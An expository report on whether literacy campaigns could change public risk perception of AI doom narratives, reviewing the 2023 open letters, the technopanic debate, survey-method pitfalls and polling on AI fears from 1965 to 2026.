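# Media literacy campaigns and AI doom narratives: the evidence on changing public risk perception

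## What a literacy campaign against AI doom narratives would have to change

Since 2023, many scientists, company heads and campaigners have publicly warned that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning that it could cause humanity to die out or permanently lose control of its future. A doom narrative is a public account, true or false, in which advanced AI is likely to cause such a catastrophe. Some critics regard the warnings as a media panic and propose education as the remedy. They expect that much of the fear would fade if people better understood AI and how news stories about it are made. Researchers can test this prediction about risk perception (what people believe and feel about a risk), as well as the assumption that the warnings frightened people in the first place.

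### The warnings

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The institute asked AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not act quickly. The letter covered propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as loss of control over civilisation. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and of Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in the field. In its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute added that it did not want to ban AI research in general or systems already on the market. The Center for AI Safety reported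 in its newsletter that the institute later collected over 50,000 signatures for another letter, about a moratorium on superintelligence.

*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024), a critical primer on the warnings about AI, recounts interviews by the researchers Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec with signatories of the pause letter. Most of the interviewees did not foresee an apocalypse, and many cared far more about present-day problems. One signatory, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter.

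A much shorter text followed on 30 May 2023. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed the single sentence in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio again, Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence contains no probability, date or mechanism, so it is more a claim about priorities than a forecast. Its sponsors were open about wanting to change public conversation. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they said they hoped to "open up discussion" of severe risks that people find hard to raise. The announcement on the web forum LessWrong, *Statement on AI Extinction*, expressed the same hope in terms of the "overton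 window", the range of views that people can voice and still be taken seriously.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, went much further. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organisation that has studied the problem for over two decades. They write that if anyone builds a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, with anything like today's methods, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". They say they are not exaggerating for effect and hope to rally both decision-makers and "regular people". The publisher lists the book as an instant New York Times bestseller. Its central claim is conditional. As the reviewer for Lawfare observed, the real focus is on what might happen if engineers succeed in building a superintelligence. A reader can therefore accept the one-sentence statement and reject the book, or accept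 the book's conditional claim and think that nobody will ever build such an AI.

### The charge of technopanic, and the reply

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, has used the word "technopanic" since at least 2013 for intense public, political and academic reactions to new media and technologies. In their primer, Thierer, Taylor Barkley and the communications researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt accept that AI can do real harm and that many of its critics argue calmly, but they object to fear appeals. They argue that frightening stories attract readers. A Guardian editor reported five times as many readers for worst-case AI scenarios as for best-case ones. They say newsrooms short of money and time then run more such stories and copy one another. Politicians, in their view, respond to whichever harm looks most prominent and write rules that smother useful inventions, as they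 believe happened with nuclear power. Using a diagram from two analysts at the Center for Data Innovation, they expect fear to rise, peak and then fall as people get used to the technology.

Weiss-Blatt and colleagues see literacy as a way to make the AI panic subside sooner. They want journalists to explain how AI systems work, audiences to ask what motivates people who make sweeping predictions, and politicians to educate the public about the real technology. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Weiss-Blatt proposes that every story about out-of-control AI should tell readers who is giving the warning, which ideas shaped it and who funds the work. She concludes that an informed public is the best defence against both inflated promises and paralysing fears.

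Others reach similar conclusions for different reasons. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats AI doom as the latest in a series of false alarms that includes mass famine, overpopulation and peak oil. *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews from 2020 with 25 scholars, who agreed that stories about AI swing unhelpfully between threat and miracle cure. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* was an early statement of the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws concern away from AI's present harms.

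Little of this is evidence about the public. Readership figures help explain why editors commission frightening articles, but people can click on an article without believing it. Chubb and colleagues collected scholars' impressions of the dominant stories, and say that they did not study the stories directly. Lewis lists only alarms that he counts as false, so his list cannot show how often alarms turn out to be false. One of his examples is a pandemic warning, which he dismisses because Covid-19 killed 7 million people and not tens of millions.

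The best-developed reply concerns how much proof a warning needs. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024), a philosopher who signed the pause letter, argues that the worse a possible disaster, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. In a simple version of the arithmetic, let p be the probability of the disaster, L the loss if it happens and c the cost of guarding against it. A precaution that works is worthwhile when p × L > c, or p > c/L, so the threshold falls as L grows. Price uses aviation as his yardstick. About 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year give a rate of roughly one accident in ten million flights, which he treats as a very crude upper limit on the risk one might accept from a technology that threatens the species. Emergency room doctors already reason this way when they accept many false alarms in order to miss few heart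 attacks. On this view, *Nature*'s editors, who dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" in 2023, needed a far stronger case than they offered.

Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody can measure the probability of an AI disaster. He answers that risk managers always work with rough expert judgements. Before the Challenger exploded, for example, NASA's managers aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 Space Shuttle launches, while its engineers guessed one in 100. The second objection, known as Pascal's mugging, is that if a large enough imagined loss can outweigh even the smallest probability, the principle would forbid almost everything. Price replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny. This seems the weakest step in his argument, because Lewis rejects those probabilities as having "no basis in fact", and experts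 disagree widely about them.

The two sides also have different responses in mind. Price is mostly defending attention and research, for which c is small. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues are thinking of chip surveillance, bans on private development and world government, for which c is enormous. The low bar for attention and research is no argument for these measures. Price's principle also doesn't justify any particular headline, since newspapers may well sensationalise a risk that deserves serious study.

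### Three kinds of campaign

People who call for "better public understanding" can mean quite different activities. Media literacy is the skill of judging a message's source, purpose and credibility. Schools, libraries and nonprofits such as the News Literacy Project in the United States teach it, usually with the stated aim of helping people judge news better, whatever the subject. Weiss-Blatt's questions about who is warning and who pays are media literacy applied to AI. A pupil who learned to ask them properly would also ask them about a technology company's advertisement.

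AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems work and fail, and skill in using them. Universities, schools and companies offer courses in it. Someone can be strong in either AI literacy or media literacy and weak in the other. For example, an engineer who understands neural networks may still share a fabricated quotation.

Awareness campaigns try to raise concern. The Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute all run them openly, through letters, statements and books. The campaigns may also teach people something about AI, but the organizations measure success by attention and political action.

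Industry campaigns blur these lines because their sponsors describe persuasion as education. TechNet, a network of technology executives, set out to "educate the public" about how AI improves lives and keeps people safe, according to its *AI for America is a $25 million initiative*. Build American AI, an offshoot of the pro-AI political fund Leading the Future, was created to run advertisements favouring federal over state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the group had about $50 million, listed "public education" among its activities, and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* points out that the group based its claim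 of grassroots support on a mailing list it had built mostly through paid advertisements. These awareness campaigns promote AI instead of warning about it, so a study of one would reveal little about the effects of a neutral course.

One AI literacy programme, the University of Helsinki's free online course Elements of AI, does take on doom narratives explicitly. *Implications*, the overview of its last chapter, lists a section on predicting the future. *About predicting the future*, a copy of that section that a learner seems to have posted in 2018, includes a part headed "the Terminator isn't coming". The section begins with what amounts to a media literacy lesson. It advises learners to distrust anyone who explains everything with a single argument, and cites the political scientist Philip Tetlock's finding that forecasters with many small ideas do better than those with one big idea.

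The course then tells learners what to conclude. It says that machines that become conscious and turn on humanity, or that kill everyone to free up resources for making paper clips, belong to science fiction. Its reasons are that AI methods are just automated reasoning on well-understood principles, that a self-improving system would run into ever harder problems, and that a superintelligent machine would realise nobody wants a planet-sized paper clip factory. Researchers who worry about such machines mostly accept the last point but deny that it removes the danger, since a machine could understand what people want and have no motive to provide it. The course's wording may have changed since 2018, which was well before ChatGPT.

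However, this is one part of one chapter in a general course. No known campaign declares doom narratives its main target, but one may exist, since media literacy organisations run many programmes, some small and local.

### What could change

A campaign of any of these kinds could shift at least five things, and survey researchers ask about each separately:

- Perceived likelihood: how probable people think the catastrophe is.
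- Perceived severity: how bad they think it would be. For extinction most people presumably answer near the top of the scale already, so there is little room to move.
- Worry: how much the prospect troubles them.
- Salience: how high the issue ranks among the problems they think important. A person can find AI alarming when a pollster brings it up and never think of it otherwise.
- Support for policy, such as compulsory safety tests or a ban on superintelligence.

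Ruth, an invented respondent, is a 52-year-old bus driver who attends an evening course on AI. She answers the same questions before and after the course.

| Question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes human extinction this century | 10% | 4% |
| How bad that would be (0 to 10) | 10 | 10 |
| Worry about it (1 to 5) | 3 | 3 |
| Rank of AI among the country's problems | 12th | 5th |
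| Support for compulsory safety tests (1 to 5) | 3 | 5 |

Ruth now thinks extinction is less likely, but she can picture it more clearly, so she is as worried as before. The teacher spent an evening on fraud and jobs, and she now ranks AI higher among national problems. She also learned that companies test their own products, which bothered her. A researcher would conclude that the course had reassured her if they asked only how likely she thinks extinction is, but that it had alarmed her if they asked only about company testing.

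Even the answer in the first row can combine two beliefs. Ruth's 10 percent might come from a 50 percent chance that somebody builds a superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that it would then kill everyone. If the course persuades her that the chance of anybody building it is only 20 percent, her answer drops to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2), although she believes Yudkowsky and Soares' conditional claim as much as before.

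### Less afraid, or better informed?

Suppose a campaign lowers the average estimate of extinction risk by five percentage points. Whether that is an improvement depends on the true risk and on whose estimates changed. If the real risk were 5 percent, a person who went from 30 percent to 10 would have become more accurate, and a person who went from 5 percent to 0 would have become less accurate. Because there is no agreed figure for the true risk, a fall in the average estimate after a campaign does not by itself show that people learned something, and neither does a rise after a warning.

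Researchers can still test whether people's beliefs about factual questions are accurate. Some people may wrongly believe that the pause letter demanded a halt to all AI research, or that no serious scientist fears extinction. Correcting the first belief would probably make the warnings look less extreme, while correcting the second might well make people more worried. Misinformation researchers use a related measure called discernment, which is the gap between belief in true claims and belief in false ones. A lesson that lowered belief in both equally would not improve discernment and would only make people more sceptical in general.

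### How to read the studies

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign the message each person sees. They might recruit 1,000 people, give half an article warning of AI catastrophe and the other half, the control group, an article about gardening, and then ask everyone how worried they are about AI. Because assignment is random, the groups should be alike on average in age, politics and prior opinion. If their answers differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from what they read.

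If average worry, on a scale from 1 to 5, is 3.4 among those who read the warning and 3.2 in the control group, the effect is 0.2 scale points. One person in five may have moved up a full point and the rest not at all, or everybody may have moved a little; the average would be the same. The scale spans four points, so the shift is 5 percent of its range. Many researchers also divide the effect by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people differ from each other. If that is 1 point, the effect is 0.2 standard deviations, which most social scientists would call small. With that standard deviation and 500 people in each group, the 95 percent margin of error on the difference is about 0.12 points, so the data are consistent with a true effect between roughly 0.08 and 0.32 points.

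A before-and-after study asks the same people the same questions before and after an event, such as a public lecture, usually with no comparison group. If worry rises by half a point, the cause may be the lecture or that week's news. People who choose to attend a lecture on AI risk are also not very typical. To address these problems, researchers can question similar people who did not attend and subtract their change from the attendees' change.

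Poll trends are weaker still as evidence of causes. Pollsters question a new sample each time, so the trends show that opinion moved but not why. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues, for instance, cite Monmouth University polls to support their account of how the panic affected the public. In those polls, worry about AI as a threat to humanity's existence rose by more than ten points between 2015 and 2023. But Monmouth published the second poll on 15 February 2023, five weeks before the pause letter, so neither of that year's open letters caused the rise. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also cite a rise in general concern that the Pew Research Center recorded between December 2022 and August 2023. That period includes both letters, but also the months in which many people first tried ChatGPT.

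Comparisons between countries have the same problem. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the foundation Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. According to Fortune (2025), his evidence was that 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries differ in their press, politics and recent economic history, any of which could explain some or all of the gap.

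Experiments can also mislead when they test several outcomes. A researcher who measures all five outcomes above and tests each at the usual 5 percent threshold has about a 23 percent chance of at least one false positive even if the message does nothing (1 − 0.95⁵, if the tests are independent). To guard against this, researchers can preregister the study by publishing their hypotheses, main outcome and method of analysis before they collect data. Readers can then see whether the researchers later picked the one result that came out well.

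A demand effect occurs when respondents change their answers to match what they guess the researcher wants to hear. Someone who has just read a page about extinction and is then asked how much they fear it can guess the expected answer. Random assignment does not remove the problem, because a control group that reads about gardening gets no such hint. Researchers can disguise the study's purpose or ask again weeks later, when the hint has faded. They can also measure something that takes a little effort, such as writing to a politician.

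## Public opinion on thinking machines before ChatGPT

Before OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, few people had knowingly used such a system, but polls already found plenty of unease about AI. The warnings of 2023 therefore cannot be the only source of public unease. Much of the earlier unease concerned jobs and privacy, though, and pollsters seldom asked about extinction.

### Electronic brains

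When computers first reached offices, the metaphor of an "electronic brain" helped people picture the new machine but also made them anxious about being replaced, according to a Penn State article on researcher Yood's work. Computer manufacturers responded with a large publicity campaign that included testimony before Congress.

Few workers seem to have feared for their own jobs. In 1965 Louis Harris & Associates asked Americans whether they felt threatened by automation at work. According to Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, a short history of such polls, only 8 percent did, and more than three in four said automation would make no difference.

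People were more pessimistic about computers' effects on society as a whole. *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (Social Survey Research Centre, 1972), a study for the Canadian government, reports interviews with 1,030 people in June 1971. Seventy percent agreed that computers would cause unemployment, and 62 percent agreed that computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers. Twenty-eight percent agreed and 60 percent disagreed that "computers will take over our personal lives", the statement closest to today's worry about losing control. Only 14 percent thought computers could think the way humans can. Few people were speaking from experience, since just 13 percent reported direct contact with a computer.

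The Canadian researchers made their own version of the literacy argument, writing that fears caused by ignorance and misconception could change, while well-founded or deep-rooted ones probably could not. But in their data, the people most positive about the technology's benefits tended to have an "unrealistic view of the computer", seeing it either as an intelligent machine or as just another appliance.

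It is hard to say whether such fears then grew or shrank. A 1971 survey by AFIPS, a federation of American computing societies, and Time magazine found that 54 percent of respondents agreed that computers dehumanize society by treating everyone as a number. *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (Ahl, 1976) found that only 37 percent of adults agreed with the same statement. However, the 843 people in this survey for the magazine Creative Computing came from Germany as well as the United States, so the two samples differed. Some years later, Australians surveyed for *A survey of attitudes toward computers* expressed much concern about jobs, dehumanization and the control computers could exercise over their lives.

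In eight surveys between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, asked an updated version in 2018. About as many people disagreed as in the past, but agreement was 12 percentage points lower than in 2003 and "don't know" was 18 points higher. Opinion may have changed, but Zhang and Dafoe point out that they had also changed the wording to "automation and AI" and moved the survey from the telephone to the internet, where people may say "don't know" more readily.

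### Robots in Europe, extinction in America

The Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey, asked about robots in 2012, 2014 and 2017. More than 80,000 people answered across the three rounds. According to a summary by Accenture, 70 percent of respondents in 2012 had a positive view of robots, and 76 percent agreed that robots are good for society because they help people. euRobotics' *Eurobarometer survey on autonomous systems published by the EC* (2015) reports that 72 percent agreed in 2014 that robots are good for society for this reason. The 2017 round covered AI too, and 88 percent agreed that robots and AI require careful management.

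Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* reports that 87 percent of respondents had never used a robot. In the second round, 82 percent of people with experience of robots had a positive view of them, compared with 60 percent of those without, according to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining*. That fits the idea that familiarity reduces fear, although people who already like robots are presumably also more willing to buy one. These questions describe machines that help people, so someone could agree with every statement and still fear a superintelligence.

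In a 2013 British survey from Sciencewise, a programme for public dialogue about science, 67 percent of respondents were generally positive about robots, but 90 percent would be uncomfortable with a robot caring for children or elderly parents (Robohub, *New survey on public attitudes towards robots*).

Monmouth University polled 1,005 American adults by telephone between 30 March and 2 April 2015, eight years before the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It asked how worried they were that AI "could eventually pose a threat" to humanity's survival. Sixteen percent were very worried and 28 percent somewhat worried, a total of 44 percent.

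Some of the detailed results support the critics who hope education will reduce fear. Only 28 percent of college graduates were worried, compared with 54 percent of people with no more than a high school education. Worry was also lower among people who relied heavily on technology. However, knowledge of AI itself made little difference. Of the people who had heard a lot about recent developments, 44 percent were worried, compared with 47 percent of those who had heard nothing. The first group had only about 120 people, so its margin of error is around nine points. Even so, these results show no sign that news about AI either frightened or reassured people. Graduates differ from other people in income and occupation as well as knowledge, and any of these might explain why they worried less.

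Monmouth also repeated a question that the polling firm Cambridge Reports had asked in 1987 about the effect on society if scientists developed AI. The share expecting more harm than good was 39 percent in 1987 and 42 percent in 2015, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share expecting more good than harm fell from 20 percent to 11 percent, and more people expected equal amounts of both.

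### The 2018 American survey

For Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the most thorough of the period, YouGov questioned 2,000 American adults online between 6 and 14 June 2018. After reading a short definition of AI with five examples of its use, 41 percent supported developing it and 22 percent opposed it. Support was 57 percent among college graduates and 29 percent among people with a high school education or less.

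Respondents then chose one answer to describe the long-run effect on humanity of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. Twelve percent chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned possible human extinction, and another 22 percent chose "on balance bad". Twenty-six percent expected a good or extremely good outcome, and 18 percent said they didn't know. The median respondent thought there was a 54 percent chance that such machines would exist by 2028.

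Yet AI was not much of a priority. Respondents also rated 15 global risks by their likelihood within ten years and their impact, and they rated harmful consequences of AI low on both. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that the average American may not have seen AI as a serious global risk, or may have expected the danger to be more than ten years away. Either way, the gap between worry and salience existed well before the open letters.

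Zhang and Dafoe also tested the effects of different messages about AI. Respondents read that the United States and China were starting an AI arms race, and some then read a short news article. One version quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people rather than destroying civilisation. It had no detectable effect on support for military AI or for cooperation with China. Another, quoting Elon Musk on the risk of a catastrophic war, slightly reduced support for military investment. The experiment measured policy preferences, so the Hawking article may have frightened people without changing which policies they supported.

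### Three decades of newspaper coverage

In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) searched more than 3 million New York Times articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found over 8,000 and paid three online workers to read each one. The workers rated its relevance to AI and its outlook, from pessimistic to optimistic, on five-point scales. They also marked any hopes and fears in it, such as better healthcare or humans losing control of AI. Fast and Horvitz averaged the ratings, but counted a hope or fear as present if even one worker had marked it.

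They chose the one-vote rule after checking by hand which paragraphs expressed a fear of military uses. Requiring two votes removed the false alarms but missed 41 percent of the real cases. Requiring only one vote missed none, but about a fifth of the paragraphs it flagged were false alarms.

Coverage of AI rose steeply from late 2009. Throughout the 30 years, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one. But the share of AI articles expressing fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. A steady rate of coding mistakes would not produce such a rise by itself, but there were only 231 mentions in three decades, or fewer than eight a year.

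Fast and Horvitz use the newspaper as a stand-in for public opinion because no other collection of texts goes back so far. To check this, they trained a program on the coded paragraphs, ran it on Reddit comments from 2010 to 2015, and found a similar rise in talk of losing control of AI. Reddit users also read the news, so the check does not show whether the concern appeared first in the news or among the public.

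The polls did not match the newspaper's coverage well. In 2015, Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good outnumbered those who expected more good by almost four to one, while the newspaper's coverage was more positive than negative. The share expecting more harm had barely changed since 1987, although fear of losing control had become much more common in the newspaper. Fast and Horvitz write that polls support their finding of growing existential fear, but they also note that those polls were recent and not repeated over time, so the polls could not have shown growth. One was a British Science Association poll, which they list under the headline that one in three believe the rise of AI is a threat to humanity.

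### Conservatives and AI

Partisan differences were limited. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang and Dafoe found that people who identified as Democrats were more supportive of developing AI than those who identified as Republicans, after controlling for age, income and other characteristics. The two groups' views on high-level machine intelligence did not differ significantly.

*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* (Castelo and Ward, 2021) examined the link more closely in five studies. In the first, 400 Americans recruited online read about AI's benefits and risks, including that it might "start to manipulate or hurt humans". They then rated how comfortable they would be relying on it. Each standard deviation of social conservatism went with 0.13 standard deviations less comfort with AI diagnosing disease, and 0.19 less with AI driving cars. Castelo and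 Ward attribute this to conservatives being more sensitive to threat and so seeing more risk. Later studies found the same pattern without the passage about risks.

These effects are small. Conservatism alone accounted for between 1 and 4 percent of the variation in comfort, and it did not significantly predict how risky people thought AI was in general, the first study's closest measure to existential risk. People who are wary of driverless cars also don't necessarily want new laws. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 local elected officials in April and May 2022 for *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*. Republicans favoured government regulation less than Democrats did, though the two parties had fairly similar expectations of what AI would do.

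### How far the numbers can be trusted

Small changes in survey questions produced very different results among Americans. In May 2017, the Pew Research Center found that 72 percent were worried, and 33 percent enthusiastic, about a future in which robots and computers can do many human jobs (Anderson, 2017). That October, AP-NORC (2017) asked how automation would affect the quality of day-to-day life, and 41 percent expected it to improve while 22 percent expected it to get worse.

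Questions about humanity's future varied just as much. A Scott Rasmussen poll produced the highest figure, according to Hot Air's *Poll* (2019), a post on an American political site.

| Poll | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, 2015 | How worried are you that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence? | 44% very or somewhat worried |
| Zhang and Dafoe, 2018 | What long-run effect on humanity do you expect from high-level machine intelligence? | 12% "extremely bad", possibly extinction |
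| Rasmussen, 2019 | Is AI a threat to the human race? | 57% at least somewhat of a threat |

These results do not establish that fear collapsed by 2018 and then returned. A person can be somewhat worried about something that "could eventually" happen without expecting it. Rasmussen's two groups, 57 and 43 percent, add up to 100, so the figures include no separate share for undecided respondents.

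Many respondents were probably making up their minds as they answered. In the Monmouth poll, 30 percent had never heard the term "artificial intelligence", but only 1 percent volunteered that they didn't know how worried they were about it. The extinction question also followed a set of scenarios that probably didn't reassure people, including armed drones choosing which buildings to attack and machines managing safety at nuclear plants. In Zhang and Dafoe's survey, the average answers implied that about eight of the 15 global risks would strike within ten years, each seriously harming at least a tenth of the world's population. Zhang and Dafoe suspect that people drifted towards the middle of the scale, and they warn against taking the probabilities literally.

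The surveys show that a large minority of Americans told pollsters they were worried about AI and human survival years before the 2023 letters, and that fears about jobs were decades older. They are much weaker evidence of trends. Pew's regular series on excitement and concern about AI began only in 2021, and answers to the few earlier questions that pollsters repeated did not all become more fearful. Ipsos' *Americans Getting Less Concerned, More Upbeat About Automation*, for example, reports that worry about losing one's job to automation fell by nine points among employed Americans between 2017 and 2018, to 26 percent.

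### Did films cause the fear?

Monmouth's poll did not ask about films, so it cannot show whether they made people worry about AI. People often assume they did, and Hot Air's writer joked that the worried majority must include at least a few people who had never seen a Terminator film. It is reasonable to guess that fiction worried the respondents who had heard nothing about recent developments in AI, but the survey question itself may also have prompted their worry.

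Timing does not settle whether fiction drove these fears either. In 1971, more than a quarter of Canadians expected computers to take over their personal lives. That was 13 years before *The Terminator*, but three years after *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which features a murderous computer. In the New York Times, the link between AI and the keyword "science fiction" was strongest in the early 1990s, well before fear of losing control rose, although articles about AI's role in fiction became more common over the whole period. Fast and Horvitz's own description of that fear refers to films, citing "Skynet or 'Ex Machina' scenarios". But the articles they quote to illustrate the rise are about real people: computer scientists debating limits on research in 2009, and Musk and Hawking expressing worries in 2015.

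The best evidence on how people respond to stories about AI comes from Britain. In *Scary Robots* (2019), Stephen Cave, Kate Coughlan and Kanta Dihal presented 1,078 people with eight common narratives about AI, four hopeful and four fearful. Stories about automation were the best known, followed by the idea that AI would become more powerful than humans. A quarter of respondents thought AI meant robots, which looks like the influence of film and television. But only two of the eight narratives, that AI would make life easier and that it would extend life, aroused more excitement than concern. The other two hopeful ones did not, so even stories without killer machines could cause unease.

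Zhang (2021), in *Public Opinion Toward Artificial Intelligence*, says that the public, unlike AI researchers, tends to think of AI as humanlike. Films may encourage this, but people also see minds in all sorts of objects. Researchers would have to run experiments with films to determine their effect.

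## Public opinion on AI from 2023 to 2026

Americans became much more concerned about AI during the first seven months of 2023, and their overall level of concern has hardly changed since in Pew's regular polls. In those seven months, both of that year's open letters on AI appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4, and millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. Critics can point to the increase as the panic they describe, but GPT-4 and first-time chatbot use could also explain it.

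### The jump and the plateau

The Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the whole series:

| Survey dates | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
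| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 15 points in total, 14 of them between two surveys less than eight months apart. Between those surveys, the middle group shrank by ten points and the excited group by five. These net changes do not show which individuals changed their minds. Some people may have moved from the excited group to the middle group while others moved from the middle group to the concerned group.

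Changes in Pew's methods probably did not cause the jump in concern. In 2021 the question opened with a short definition and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew had dropped that wording by December 2022, yet the answers barely differed from those in 2021. Pew added some telephone interviews only after June 2024, when concern had already levelled off.

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) describes concern among young adults as still rising, although the national figure has been flat since 2023. The share of adults under 30 who were more concerned than excited was 31 percent before the earlier jump in concern, 42 percent in Pew's August 2023 survey and 55 percent in June 2026. The national figure was 52 percent in both of those surveys, so young adults went from being less concerned than the average American to slightly more concerned,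 and some older people have presumably become less concerned.

Pew's latest report, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), suggests that the plateau may not have held in 2026. In its survey of 5,273 adults between 12 and 18 October, more people worried that AI was moving too fast. The shares expecting it to harm the environment and school education over the next 20 years rose sharply, mainly because of young adults. Because these are not fears of extinction, a campaign that rebutted doom narratives would not affect them.

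Other pollsters recorded a different trend from Pew's. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026 (Gallup, 2026). On a similar question, the share who expect AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Gallup's results alone would suggest that public concern eased after 2023 and then returned. Pew asks about feelings and Gallup asks for an overall judgment, so people who found chatbots useful may have changed their judgment while remaining uneasy.

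Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five recent random-sample surveys of Americans. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, but the margin depended heavily on whether people could choose a middle answer. Gallup offered one, and 52 percent chose it, leaving 39 percent negative and 9 percent positive. Quinnipiac's March poll asked people to choose between more harm and more good, and found 55 percent negative and 34 percent positive. If the two questions had otherwise been the same, 25 points of Gallup's middle 52 would have gone to the positive side and 16 to the negative, with the rest undecided. The comparison is inexact because Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Gallup about society, but it would still be a mistake to count everyone in the middle as worried about AI.

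People can expect both harm and benefit from AI, so the same survey can support an optimistic or a pessimistic headline. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5 percent agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7 percent agreed that it would have valuable ones. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both. In the same survey, 45.4 percent thought such uses would make life better for the average person, and 34.9 percent thought they would make it worse.

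### Asking about the end of humanity

Poll questions about AI and human survival have become common since 2023. YouGov (2023), a polling firm that recruits people to an online panel, asked 20,810 Americans one such question on 3 April 2023, twelve days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter. The technology site Android Central reported another poll, which YouGov ran for Yahoo in October 2025.

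Three more polls came out within two weeks in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development of advanced AI. Public First, a London research firm, ran one for Politico, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) gives the results. The other two were CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

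| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | Concern that "AI will cause the end of the human race" | 46% very or somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo and YouGov, October 2025, in Android Central | Chance that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico, September 2026, in The Express Tribune | Risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% moderate, significant or almost certain |
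| CBS News, September 2026 | Worry that AI models will "act on their own to harm people" | A majority |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Concern that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

The questions differ too much for the column of results to be read as a steady rise from 46 to 73 percent. YouGov asked in 2023 about something AI *will* do, while Quinnipiac asked about something that future systems "could potentially" do. A person who thinks the chance is 1 percent can honestly tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned. YouGov used its older wording again in September 2026, and 61 percent of liberals and 44 percent of conservatives said they were concerned. Even the share among liberals was lower than the share of all Americans who told Quinnipiac they were concerned.

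The way people answer a poll also affects its results. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 13 percent took neither side. Quinnipiac interviews people by telephone, where it is harder to avoid a question, and only about 2 percent gave no answer. Excluding the undecided raises YouGov's 2023 figure from 46 to 53 percent, even though nobody changed their mind.

Politico's headline figure combines the 17 percent of respondents who called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", the 20 percent who called the risk "significant" and the 26 percent who called it "moderate". Counting only the first two groups would give 37 percent. "Moderate" also has no fixed meaning, so one respondent may use it for a 2 percent chance and another for a 50 percent chance.

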